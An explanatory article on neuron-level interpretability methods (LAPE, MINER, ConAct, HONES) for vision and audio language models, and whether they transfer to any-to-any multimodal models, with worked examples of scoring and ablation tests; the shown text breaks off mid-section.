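# Does neuron-level analysis carry over from vision and audio language models to any-to-any multimodal models?

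## What does it mean for neuron-level analysis to carry over to an any-to-any model?

Neuron-level analysis is a branch of interpretability research, the effort to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Researchers score the network's individual hidden units, or neurons, pick out the few that seem to matter most for some kind of input, and switch them off to see what the network can no longer do. They first developed the approach on text-only language models. They have since applied it to multimodal models that answer questions about pictures or recordings, and have found small sets of neurons whose removal makes those answers much worse.

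An any-to-any model can accept and generate several modalities (kinds of data, such as text, images and sound) in many combinations. For example, it can take a spoken sentence and produce a picture. Whether neuron-level analysis still works in such a model depends on what a neuron is, which part of the model produces the picture, and what "works" means.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which operate on a sequence of tokens. In text, tokens are words or fragments of words. A transformer replaces each token with a vector of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. The running vector at one token's position is called the residual stream.

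Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward layer then works on each position by itself. Leaving out normalisation, and writing tᵢ for the vector of token i, the steps are:

aᵢ = tᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

hᵢ = Act(W₁ aᵢ)

tᵢ′ = aᵢ + W₂ hᵢ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, vⱼ is the information taken from token j, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and Act is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A neuron is one entry of hᵢ, so a model with L layers and N entries per layer has L × N neurons. Each neuron has a separate value, called its activation, at every token, rather than one value for a whole image or sentence.

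The last line also shows what switching a neuron off does. The product W₂hᵢ is a sum in which each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed direction (its column of W₂). Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its term from the residual stream, and every later layer then computes from the altered stream. This is a causal test because the experimenter changes the neuron and observes the output, whereas a correlation would only show that the two vary together.

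Many current language models, including the Qwen family, use a gated feed-forward layer, in which hᵢ is the product of the gate, Act(W_g aᵢ), and W_u aᵢ. "The activation" can then mean either the gate alone or the whole product. The two can differ in sign, so a score that counts how often a neuron is above zero depends on which one is used.

To add images and sound to the token sequence, a model usually uses an encoder and a projector. The encoder, a separate network trained on pictures or recordings, produces feature vectors, and the small projector converts them to the size and format that the language model expects. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) describes a complete model of this kind with about 0.1 billion parameters. Two frozen encoders supply image and speech features, and lightweight projectors map them into the text sequence at placeholder positions. The language-model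 transformer, or backbone, then handles them like any other token. Alternatively, a tokenizer can turn a picture or recording into a sequence of discrete codes from a fixed codebook, much like words from a vocabulary.

### Where the question comes from

The question comes from *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, October 2024), which presented a method that scores every feed-forward neuron separately for the text, image, video or audio tokens in a prompt and keeps the top scorers as "modality-specific neurons". The paper tests the method on Qwen2-VL, which takes text, images and video, and Qwen2-Audio, which takes text and sound. It lists this narrow range as a limitation and names any-to-any models, and datasets with more diverse modalities, as future work.

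Both Qwen models answer in text, so an "image neuron" in Qwen2-VL can only be a neuron that matters for image input. In an any-to-any model, the term could also mean a neuron that matters for generating images. A model that takes in and produces text, images and sound has nine pairings of input and output modality, and tests that use text answers cover only three of them.

Huang and colleagues left the encoders alone and searched only the backbone's feed-forward layers because they wanted the neurons of all modalities to come from one common set. This is easy in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio, since all of each model's tokens pass through a single backbone. Several any-to-any designs have no such common set.

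Few others had studied this question by then. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) acknowledged models that both understand and generate images within one transformer, but excluded them because there were no mechanistic studies of them to review.

### Five ways to produce an output

*Dynin-Omni* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts multimodal models into three types. Perception-centric models mostly interpret inputs and sometimes produce speech, compositional models pass generation to outside modules, and native models generate within a single backbone. For neuron-level analysis, it is more useful to divide models more finely, by which component's weights compute the output.

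| How the model produces output | Open-weight example | In → out | Neurons behind a generated image or sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Qwen2-VL | text, images, video → text | none |
| Backbone conditions external generators | NExT-GPT | text, images, video, sound → text, images, sound | backbone, then separate diffusion models |
| Backbone with attached speech generator | Qwen2.5-Omni | text, images, video, sound → text, speech | backbone, then speech generator |
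| One stream of discrete tokens | Emu3 | text, images, video → text, images | backbone |
| Separate weights for different token types | BAGEL | text, images → text, images | two sets of weights that share attention |

The format of a model's inputs does not determine which modalities it can output. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that takes in images and audio as discrete tokens, much as a single-stream generator would, but outputs only text.

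GILL and NExT-GPT join a language model to diffusion models, which generate a picture or sound by removing noise from a random start over many steps. The language model produces an input that guides the diffusion model's output. Kim and colleagues put the recent HyperCLOVAX-8B-Omni in the same group because it relies on the large image generator FLUX. A search confined to the language model backbone can find neurons that affect this guiding input, but not the neurons in the diffusion model that generate the picture or sound.

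Qwen2.5-Omni instead splits the work between two transformers. The Thinker understands the input and writes text, and the Talker produces speech codes that a decoder turns into a waveform. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which documents software for running such models, notes that the system can skip the Talker and the waveform stage when a user wants only text. So a neuron study that runs Qwen2.5-Omni on question-answering benchmarks has studied a model that takes many kinds of input and produces only text, rather than an any-to-any one.

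Chameleon and Emu3 have no separate generator, and their backbones predict image codes one after another, as they predict words. Dynin-Omni also uses a shared vocabulary of codes, but instead of predicting them left to right, it starts with masked positions and fills them in over several passes. Kim and colleagues gave it no modality-specific subnetworks, so text, image and speech tokens all use the same feed-forward neurons. Among generative models, it is the closest to the setting Huang and colleagues studied.

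Some module must still turn the codes into pixels or sound waves. In Dynin-Omni, this module is a frozen network that only reconstructs the output from them. In Meituan's *LongCat-Next* (2026), the audio side includes a refinement network based on flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The difference between generating codes and using an external generator is therefore a matter of degree.

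The last row of the table is the mixture-of-transformers. In *MODUS*, Ye, An and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL further to convert between many visual modalities. Their model has two "experts" with independent parameters that attend to the same sequence. The "1D" expert handles text, bounding boxes and similar strings of symbols, and the "2D" expert generates images and image-like maps. For an input image, the 1D expert processes the semantic features and the 2D expert processes the reconstruction features. Layer and index are no longer enough to identify a neuron, because each expert has its own neuron 500 in layer 10.

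Mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, occur across all five rows. LongCat-Next uses them in a backbone that its developers call modality-agnostic. *OmniVChat* (2026) reports that Ming-Omni has a separate router for each modality. A neuron in one of these blocks has an activation only for tokens routed to that block, which complicates any average over "all image tokens".

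### Which open models count in late 2026

The label "omnimodal" doesn't reliably show whether a model is any-to-any. *Omni-Persona* (2026) describes "omnimodal" models as a step toward any-to-any generation, but gives as an example Qwen2.5-Omni, which returns only text and speech. *WeMM-Video* (2026), from Tencent, uses "omni-modal" for a family of models built to understand video with sound.

The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* has a more useful list, which gives the inputs and outputs of several dozen supported models. Only two of them, Ming-flash-omni 2.0 and Dynin-Omni, both accept and return text, images and sound. They are at opposite ends of the classification. Ming-flash-omni generates images with a diffusion transformer and speech with a speech module, while Dynin-Omni predicts everything in its backbone. Dynin-Omni is also smaller, with roughly 8 billion parameters. Ant Ling's page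 for an earlier open release of Ming-flash-omni, *Ming-flash-omni-Preview*, gives 103 billion, with 9 billion active per token.

That list is not complete. LongCat-Next is open and reads and writes text, images and audio in one autoregressive stream, but its 68.5 billion total parameters make neuron-by-neuron work demanding. *NExT-OMNI* (2025) comes with code and checkpoints and uses a discrete form of flow matching. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) and *Modaliff* (2026) both generate text, images and audio by diffusion over tokens. MODUS is any-to-any in a different sense. Its project page, *MODUS* (2026), lists 15 modalities, which makes 225 pairings. These modalities include captions, images, depth maps, edge maps and feature vectors, but not sound.

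Dynin-Omni looks like the most convenient of these models for a first neuron study because it is fairly small and open and has no separate weights for each modality. However, it fills in masked tokens over repeated passes, so each neuron has a new activation at every pass, and the existing scores are not designed for this.

### The method, the findings or the neurons

If someone runs MINER on Dynin-Omni and reports that neuron-level analysis carries over, the claim could be about the method, the findings or particular neurons. Each of these claims needs its own experiment.

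The method carries over if the procedure runs on the new model and the neurons it selects pass a causal test, meaning that deactivating them does more harm than deactivating equally many neurons chosen at random. Huang and colleagues applied one procedure to a vision model and an audio model, masking about 2% of neurons each time. Under the most damaging masks, the average benchmark score fell from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. Masking a random 2% had no effect in the comparison they report. The method therefore carried over from images to audio, at least for text output. By default, though, they deactivated the neurons selected for all modalities together, so the results show that the selected set matters but not whether an "audio neuron" matters for audio alone. Repeating the test on an any-to-any model also requires a way to score how much deactivation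 degrades generated images and speech.

The findings carry over if the important neurons in an any-to-any model lie at similar depths, if masking a similarly small share of them ruins performance, and if several modalities share a similar number of them. Huang and colleagues found most of their neurons in the shallow layers and only a small portion in the final ones. They also found that masking 1% had little effect and masking 5% nearly destroyed performance. The method could work on an any-to-any model even if these patterns do not recur. Emu3's final layers must select the next image code in the same way as they select the next word, so neurons that matter for images may well appear late as well as early. If this guess is right, MINER could pass every causal test on Emu3 without reproducing the earlier result about depth.

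The strictest claim is that the same neurons, identified by layer and index, matter in two models. This is meaningless for most pairs of models, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way doesn't change what the layer computes. Neuron 500 in one model therefore has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another, unless one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a common ancestor.

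Neurons can be matched between BAGEL and MODUS. Ye and colleagues initialised MODUS from the BAGEL-7B checkpoint, so every neuron in the two experts taken from BAGEL started out identical to its BAGEL counterpart. Further training changes the weights but does not reorder the neurons. One could therefore compute a mask on BAGEL, apply it unchanged to MODUS, and compare the damage with that from a random mask. One could also compute a new mask on MODUS and count the neurons that appear in both masks. No published study seems to have done either.

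The overlap expected by chance between two neuron masks depends on how their neurons are spread across layers. If each mask holds a random 2% of all neurons, about 2% of one mask will also appear in the other by chance. If both masks fall entirely within the first quarter of the layers, each covers 8% of the neurons there, and the chance overlap rises to 8%. Two models can therefore seem to share individual neurons when their masks are only concentrated at the same depth. Using random masks with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real masks corrects for this.

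The MODUS developers also released a second checkpoint that covers the same 15 modalities but is built on HunyuanImage-3.0 instead of BAGEL. Every finding about depth, sparsity and sharing could hold for both checkpoints, but comparing their neurons index by index would still be pointless because the base models are different.

Findings can also differ between models built from the same language model. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) built several image-understanding and image-generating models from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. When all tokens shared the language model's weights, training on both tasks together slightly improved understanding but harmed generation, with an image-quality score of 5.92 compared with 7.05 for training on generation alone. When all visual tokens went through a separate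 branch trained from scratch, generation improved but understanding suffered, with the average score on tests of reading text in images falling from 66.84 to 62.11. This evidence is indirect because Wu and colleagues measured tasks and layers, not neurons, but it gives little reason to expect that a mask will still select neurons with the same function when the routing changes. In the version with the separate branch, the neurons that process text have counterparts in Qwen3-1.7B, but those that process images do not.

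The method may not carry over even if the neurons keep their function. Applying a mask from BAGEL to MODUS might damage its captions as badly as it damages BAGEL's, because those neurons still serve the same function. But the same scoring procedure, run on the noisy image representations from which MODUS generates, might select neurons no better than random ones.

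## How are neurons localised in vision and audio language models?

Localisation methods all score neurons on labelled prompts, then run a causal test on the highest-scoring ones, usually between 0.5% and 2% of the total. They differ mainly in the score, which can measure how often a neuron is active, how strongly it responds, or how far it pushes the model towards a particular answer.

In the formulas below, n identifies a neuron by its layer and index, and hₙ(i) is that neuron's activation at token i.

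### How often a neuron is active

Several multimodal methods build on a score for text-only models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, wanted to find the neurons that a language model needs for one language but not for others. They ran each model on Wikipedia text, with 100 million tokens per language, and calculated how often each neuron's activation was above zero:

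P(n, c) = (1 / T_c) Σᵢ 1[hₙ(i) > 0]

c is a category, in this case a language. T_c is the number of tokens in that category's text, the sum runs over those tokens, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the neuron's firing probability for that category. In gated layers, Tang and colleagues used the gate alone rather than the whole product.

A neuron that often fires on Chinese text is not specific to Chinese if it fires just as often on everything else. Tang and colleagues therefore rescaled each neuron's probabilities to add up to 1, then calculated their entropy:

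Q(n, c) = P(n, c) / Σ_c′ P(n, c′)

LAPE(n) = −Σ_c Q(n, c) log Q(n, c)

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when one or two languages account for most of a neuron's firing and highest when the neuron fires equally often for all languages. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest values.

Rescaling discards the overall level of activity. A neuron that fires on 0.6% of tokens in one language and 0.1% in the others has the same entropy as one that fires on 60% and 10%. To exclude neurons that rarely fire, Tang and colleagues also required the firing probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2 model. A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it passes this threshold, so it can be specific to several at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific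 Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, reports that the method depends heavily on these thresholds.

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) adapted LAPE to vision-language models by replacing the languages with five visual domains: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving and remote sensing. They represented each domain with a dataset of questions about images and used nearly the same number of tokens for each, around 20 million for LLaVA-NeXT. They renamed the score DAPE, for domain activation probability entropy, and again selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Because activation patterns differ between the vision encoder, the projector and the language model, they searched each module separately.

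The printed formula for DAPE uses the raw probabilities P where LAPE uses the rescaled Q, but the surrounding text makes clear that the rescaled probabilities are intended. With raw probabilities, the sum would not be an entropy, and it would be low for neurons that fire almost never or almost always, regardless of domain.

DAPE counts all the image and question tokens in a prompt together, so a "medical" neuron could be responding to X-rays or to the vocabulary of medical questions.

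A later score compares only a neuron's two best categories. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for neurons that matter for questions about particular cultures, using images and questions with country and language labels. They kept all the questions in English, to avoid finding neurons for languages instead. Their score, Contrastive Activation Margin or ConAct, is:

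ConAct(n, c₁) = P(n, c₁) − P(n, c₂)

where c₁ is the category with the neuron's highest firing probability and c₂ the one with its second highest. For all other categories the score is minus infinity, so each neuron can belong to only one. The group's later papers on emotion use zero instead, which makes no difference as long as enough neurons have a positive margin to fill the mask.

Zhao and colleagues designed ConAct as an alternative to mean activation difference (MAD). MAD is the absolute difference between a neuron's firing probability for one category and its average firing probability over all categories. Some neurons vary widely between categories without favouring any one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation across cultures exceeded the mean for 12.27% of neurons. Two invented neurons, X and Y, show how the scores differ.

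| Neuron | Firing probability in five categories | Entropy (lower is more specific) | MAD for the first category | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.60, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Y is almost as specific as X by entropy and MAD, but its ConAct score is ten times lower because it fires nearly as often for the second category as for the first. Giving such neurons a low score is useful for separating anger from sadness. It would be a drawback in a search for modality neurons that treated images and video as separate categories, because a neuron that responded to both but not to sound would score close to zero.

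Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared firing probability alone, LAPE, MAD and ConAct on speech emotion recognition. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses ConAct by default because interventions on the neurons it selects had stronger effects. In both the culture study and the speech study, the researchers recorded gate activations, excluded padding and special markers, and used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, reasoning that activations from wrong answers would add noise.

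### How strongly a neuron responds to each modality

A prompt with a picture and a question contains two modalities, and a score for the whole prompt cannot separate them. Huang and colleagues therefore designed MINER to work with groups of tokens. The method has four stages.

The first stage sorts the tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, such as the markers a model inserts around a picture. Attention mixes the tokens' contents as they pass through the layers, but Huang and colleagues hypothesise that most of the information in a modality's tokens stays there and that only a small part, relevant to the question, moves elsewhere. They support this by showing that, on questions about videos, tokens attended far more to tokens of their own type than to others.

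Attention weights are only a rough guide to how much information moves. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about a car's licence plate, which can be answered from a small part of the picture. Once attention has copied the plate number to a text token, any neuron that responds to the number at that token counts as a text neuron, even though the information came from the picture.

The second stage scores each neuron separately for each group of tokens. Writing T_m for the tokens of modality m and I_m for their number, the three simplest scores are:

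Prob(n, m) = (1 / I_m) Σ_{i in T_m} 1[hₙ(i) > 0]

Mean(n, m) = (1 / I_m) Σ_{i in T_m} hₙ(i)

Max(n, m) = the largest hₙ(i) for i in T_m

Dividing by I_m matters because a video produces far more tokens than a question. Huang and colleagues write these formulas for an ungated layer, but the Qwen models they studied have gated layers, so it is unclear whether h is the gate or the whole product. The choice affects the mean and maximum as well as the count of active tokens.

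The choice of score can reverse a ranking of neurons. Suppose a picture has four tokens, and neuron A has an activation of 0.1 on each, while neuron B has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4. Neuron A ranks higher if the score is the share of tokens with an activation above zero, but neuron B ranks higher if the score is the mean activation, which is 1 for B and 0.1 for A.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Ranked first |
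|---|---|---|---|
| Prob | 1 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| Max | 0.1 | 4 | B |

Neuron A is always active but adds very little and does not distinguish one part of the picture from another. Neuron B could detect an object that appears in only one part. Huang and colleagues use this contrast as their main argument against relying on probability alone. However, the maximum depends on a single token, so one unusual activation among a thousand image tokens is enough to rank a neuron near the top.

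The other two scores, Attn-Q and Attn-K, are averages in which tokens count for more or less depending on attention. For Attn-Q, the weights come from how much attention each token k in the prompt pays to the tokens of modality m:

Attn-Q(n, m) = (1 / I) Σ_k Σ_{i in T_m} w_k(i) hₙ(i)

w_k(i) = exp(A_ki) / Σ_{j in T_m} exp(A_kj)

I is the number of tokens in the prompt, and A_ki is the attention weight from token k to token i. Attn-K uses attention in the opposite direction, from the tokens of modality m to token k.

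These two scores should differ less from the plain mean than their formulas suggest. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so after the exponential, no token can count more than e (about 2.7) times as much as another. If a question token gives the four image tokens attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, neuron B would score 2.8 if these weights were used directly, but it scores about 1.5 with the exponential. When attention is spread over hundreds of image tokens, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so w_k is almost uniform and both scores come close to the plain mean.

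Huang and colleagues' ablation results fit this calculation. They masked the neurons each score selected under four selection strategies and recorded the model's performance to two decimal places. Attn-K matched Mean under all four strategies, and Attn-Q differed from Mean by 0.01 under one.

MINER can combine the five scores in a weighted sum. Prob is at most 1 but Max has no upper limit, so Max can largely determine the sum unless the scores are rescaled.

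In the third stage, Huang and colleagues add up the scores over all prompts and datasets, giving each neuron one total per modality. Text occurs in every prompt, but images and video occur only in some datasets. Text totals therefore contain more terms and will tend to be larger, unless the selection rule compensates.

In the fourth stage, the researcher selects the neurons. Huang and colleagues tried four rules, which differ in whether they give each layer or modality a fixed share. The last column applies each rule to an imaginary model with 20 layers and four modalities, where the researcher wants the 800 highest scores.

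| Strategy | What it fixes | Selection in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | a share for each modality in each layer | 10 per modality per layer |
| Layer-adaptive, modality-uniform | a share for each modality | 200 per modality, from any layers |
| Layer-uniform, modality-adaptive | a share for each layer | 40 per layer, for any modalities |
| Adaptive | nothing | the 800 highest scores anywhere |

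One neuron can take several of these places, so the final mask may contain fewer than 800 neurons. A "modality-specific" neuron in MINER also may not favour one modality, because MINER ranks neurons within each modality and never compares a neuron's score for images with its score for text. A neuron with high activations for every modality could be near the top of every list. LAPE and ConAct would exclude such a neuron because they compare categories to find neurons that are selective for one.

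### What a neuron contributes to the next word

Activity scores don't measure how an active neuron affects the model's output. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates how much each neuron raises the score of the word the model is about to produce.

To choose a word, a language model takes the final residual-stream vector at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding matrix. This has a row u_w for each vocabulary item w, and the product with that row is the item's score, or logit. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each neuron has its own term in the logit:

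s(n, w) = hₙ(last) × (u_w · dₙ)

Here hₙ(last) is the neuron's activation at the last position, and dₙ is its column of W₂, the fixed direction of its output. In a gated layer, h must be the product of the gate (after its activation function) and the up-projection, since W₂ multiplies that product.

Pan and colleagues had LLaVA and InstructBLIP caption images, then ranked all the neurons for each noun in the captions. They chose nouns because these usually name something visible. If a noun had several tokens, they used only the first. To check whether the top neurons responded to the right part of an image, they arranged those neurons' activations on the image tokens in a grid and laid it over the image.

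The score takes little compute, but it covers only a neuron's direct effect on the logit. It leaves out the attention terms and any effect the neuron has by changing what later layers compute. Neurons in early layers have more later layers to act through, so the score probably understates their effect. Most of the neurons that Pan and colleagues identified are in the higher layers, as one would expect from such a score.

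The score can miss a neuron that matters because of its response to an image token. Suppose the four image tokens in the earlier example are followed by a question, and at the question's last token neuron A has an activation of 0.1 and neuron B has an activation of 0. If u_w · dₙ for the word "dog" is 5 for neuron A, its contribution is 0.5. Neuron B's contribution is 0, even if later layers got the information that there was a dog from its strong response to the fourth image token.

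### Which contributions depend on attention

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, argue that a neuron's contribution can be large but irrelevant to the task. For example, the neuron might make common answers more likely whatever is in the picture. They use a method called HONES to look for neurons whose contributions depend on the attention heads needed for the task. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer's attention layer that each move information between tokens with their own attention weights.

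HONES first finds the important heads by replacing each head's output, one at a time, with the average output of the other heads in the same layer and measuring how far the model's performance falls. Wang and colleagues kept the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, roughly where adding more heads stopped making much difference.

Next, HONES measures how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer y. The formula is like that of Pan and colleagues, but u_y stands for the whole answer instead of one word:

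c(n, y) = hₙ(last) × (u_y · dₙ)

For a short answer, u_y is the average of its tokens' unembedding rows, rescaled to length 1. For a caption, rarer words get more weight in the average, so "the" counts for less than "motorcycle".

Finally, Wang and colleagues disrupt each important head again and record how far every neuron's contribution falls. The neuron's importance is:

I(n) = Σ_k w_k × average over prompts of max(0, c(n, y) − c_k(n, y))

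where c_k is the contribution when head k is disrupted, and w_k is that head's share of the total importance of the selected heads. Taking the maximum with zero ignores any increases.

For example, neuron A might contribute 0.5 to the correct answer normally, 0.2 when the first head is disrupted and 0.6 when the second one is. The rise counts as zero, so if the heads' shares are 0.75 and 0.25, A's importance is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225. A neuron whose contribution stays at 5 whichever head is disrupted has an importance of zero. So does any neuron in a layer below all the selected heads, because disrupting a head cannot change activations that the model has already computed.

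Wang and colleagues applied HONES to question answering, reading text in images, captioning, and matching captions to images. They used the same 12,000 pictures for all four tasks and changed only the instruction, so that differences between the selected neurons would reflect the task and not the pictures. Even the matching task required the model to predict a word, since it answered "Yes" or "No" for each of 50 captions, which the researchers then ranked by the probability of "Yes".

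Their comparison with MINER, the earlier work of Huang and colleagues, does not test the whole method. The baseline for which they cite MINER takes each neuron's highest activation in a prompt and counts the prompts in which that activation is above zero. Unlike MINER, it does not separate tokens by modality or combine five scores.

### How researchers test the selected neurons

A high score does not show that the model depends on a neuron, so researchers test this by intervening on the neuron. The simplest intervention is deactivation, which sets the selected neurons' activations to zero at every token. In a gated layer, setting the gate to zero is enough, because each neuron's activation is its gate value multiplied by another value.

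Steering multiplies the activations instead. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the gates of the selected neurons by 1.5. If neurons for anger help the model recognise anger, switching them off should make it miss angry faces, and strengthening them should make it report anger more often. Because this steering only amplifies existing activity, it has no effect on a neuron whose gate is zero.

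Some studies steer more flexibly. In the speech-emotion study, Zhao and colleagues also steered the model without choosing an emotion in advance, by strengthening the neurons for whichever emotion the model had predicted on a first pass, for a weighted mixture of emotions, or for all emotions together. Wang and colleagues trained a separate multiplier for each selected neuron, with a penalty for moving the model's predictions too far from the originals. Because training almost any part of a network can improve performance, they also trained multipliers for randomly chosen neurons as a comparison.

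Pan and colleagues also edited the weights. To make a model generate one word in place of another, they adjusted dₙ for the selected neurons until those neurons favoured the new word, while keeping the change small. Unlike the other interventions, this edit is permanent and changes what a neuron writes, not how active it is.

Any large enough intervention will harm a model, so each test needs a random-mask control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of random neurons. Both emotion studies average results over five random masks, while the culture study uses one. These masks draw neurons uniformly from all layers. Zhao and colleagues report that, in pilot checks for the speech study, random masks that matched the tested neurons' count in each layer had similar effects.

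Random masks also don't control for activation size. MINER's mean and maximum scores favour neurons with large activations, and zeroing a large activation changes the residual stream more than zeroing a typical one. A MINER mask could therefore do more damage than a random one simply because it removes larger activations. A fairer control would mask unselected neurons with similar activations.

The emotion and culture studies partly avoid this problem with another comparison, which tests the same mask on different categories. For example, they switch off the anger neurons and test the model on both angry and sad voices. If only anger recognition gets worse, general damage is an unlikely explanation. Huang and colleagues' default test does not allow this comparison because it deactivates the neurons for all modalities at once.

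In the study of voices and faces, Zhao and colleagues chose neurons using 100 correctly answered examples per emotion and tested them on separate examples. They also shuffled the answer options, so that a neuron that responds to "option B" would not be mistaken for one that responds to sadness. In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues recorded how many answers changed as well as the change in accuracy, because masking neurons can change many answers without changing how many are correct.

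### Why the replacement value matters

If a neuron's normal activation is far from zero, setting it to zero can put the model in a state that it would never reach by itself. Researchers can instead set the activation to its mean or median, or to a negative number. The table shows how each choice would change the activations of neurons A and B on the four image tokens. For simplicity, the mean and median in the table are from those tokens alone, but in practice researchers would calculate them over many prompts.

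| Replacement value | Change to A (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Change to B (0, 0, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.1 on every token | 0, 0, 0, −4 |
| Mean (A: 0.1, B: 1) | none | +1, +1, +1, −3 |
| Median (A: 0.1, B: 0) | none | 0, 0, 0, −4 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 on every token | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −4.1 |

Replacing A's activation with its mean changes nothing, because A has the same activation everywhere. Setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on. If performance falls with zero but not with the mean, the model relied on that constant, not on any information about the picture. A neuron like B is usually inactive, so replacing its activation with the mean adds activity on tokens where there was none. Replacing it with the median removes only the one strong response.

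Setting a neuron's activation to a negative value reverses its output rather than just switching it off. Huang and colleagues compared zero, −0.1 and the lowest activation in the layer. They found that setting the selected neurons slightly below zero reduced performance, while setting random neurons below zero had no effect. They took this as further evidence that the selected neurons matter. The result shows that the model is sensitive to those neurons, but not whether performance fell because a useful signal was lost or because a harmful one was added. The layer minimum is even harder to interpret, since an individual neuron might never come near it in normal use.

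### What the methods assume

Researchers developed these methods for models that read a prompt and answer in words, and the methods assume several features of that setting. Some of these assumptions affect which neurons a method selects, while others matter only when researchers test the selection.

| Assumption | LAPE, DAPE and ConAct | MINER | Pan and colleagues' score | HONES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
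| Each token has one modality | no, but each prompt has one category | yes | no | no |
| The output is a word | in the test only | in the test only | yes | yes |
| One pass decides the answer | one activation per token | one activation per token | yes, for each word | yes, for the whole answer |
| All tokens use the same neurons | yes | yes | at the last position only | at the last position only |
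| Answers are right or wrong | ConAct studies: selection and test | in the test only | no | needs a correct answer |

MINER could not sort tokens into groups if a token combined, say, sound and video. The frequency scores avoid this problem only because they give the whole prompt a single label. They can be used to compare a set of image questions with a set of audio questions, but they cannot show which part of a prompt a neuron responded to.

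The two contribution scores require an unembedding matrix, which has a row for every possible output. If a model predicts discrete image codes in the same way as words, each code has a row too, and the formula would still work. But a single code does not usually correspond to a nameable object as a noun does, so it would be harder to decide which codes to score.

The contribution scores also need a single position at which the model's answer is determined. Pan and colleagues can use a new position for each word in a caption. HONES measures activations only at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and compares them with an average of the whole caption. This is reasonable for a one-word answer, but for a long caption it leaves out all neuron activity while the model is writing.

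LAPE, ConAct and MINER need one activation for each neuron at each token. A model with repeated passes, such as Dynin-Omni, produces several, so a researcher would have to choose one pass or combine the activations. LAPE and ConAct also compare one neuron's activity across categories, which requires the tokens of every category to pass through that neuron. MINER does not make this comparison, but it ranks the neurons of all modalities together. The contribution scores depend less on shared neurons because they use only the layers that process the last token.

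The last assumption is that researchers can judge the output against a reference answer. The culture and emotion studies discard prompts that the model answered wrongly, and they measure damage as a loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. MINER and HONES also allow graded measures, such as the overlap between a model's caption and captions written by people. These measures still require reference answers, which HONES also needs to select neurons.

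## What have these methods found, and how firmly?

Researchers nearly always find that switching off high-scoring neurons harms the model much more than switching off random ones. They have rarely shown that the high-scoring neurons serve one modality. The best evidence for a specific function comes from audio-language models, and it concerns attributes such as emotion, not sound as a whole.

### Does a MINER mask affect one modality?

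Huang and colleagues built a separate mask from every combination of their datasets, which gave 15 masks for Qwen2-VL and seven for Qwen2-Audio. Qwen2-VL's fall from 0.56 to 0.24 is its largest drop from any mask. Its score averages 0.40 across all 15 masks, and only two masks bring it below 0.36. Captioning also has a large effect on these scores, because three of the six measures in the average come from one captioning dataset.

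Qwen2-Audio offers the clearest check on specificity because one of its three benchmarks, MMLU, contains no sound, only written multiple-choice exam questions. For LibriSpeech, the model transcribes audiobook recordings, and for VocalSound, it sorts recordings into six types, such as laughs and coughs. The table shows the model's scores under masks that each come from a single dataset.

| Dataset used to select the mask | MMLU | LibriSpeech (words recognised) | VocalSound |
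|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

With the LibriSpeech mask, the model lost almost all its performance on MMLU but still recognised 85% of spoken words. The mask that harmed transcription most came from MMLU, a text-only benchmark. One would expect the opposite if the LibriSpeech mask consisted mainly of audio neurons and the MMLU mask mainly of text neurons.

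This doesn't rule out audio neurons. A LibriSpeech prompt contains a written instruction and special markers as well as the recording, and the default mask pools the neurons selected for all three. The entire drop in MMLU scores could therefore come from masking the neurons selected for the instruction, not those selected for the recording.

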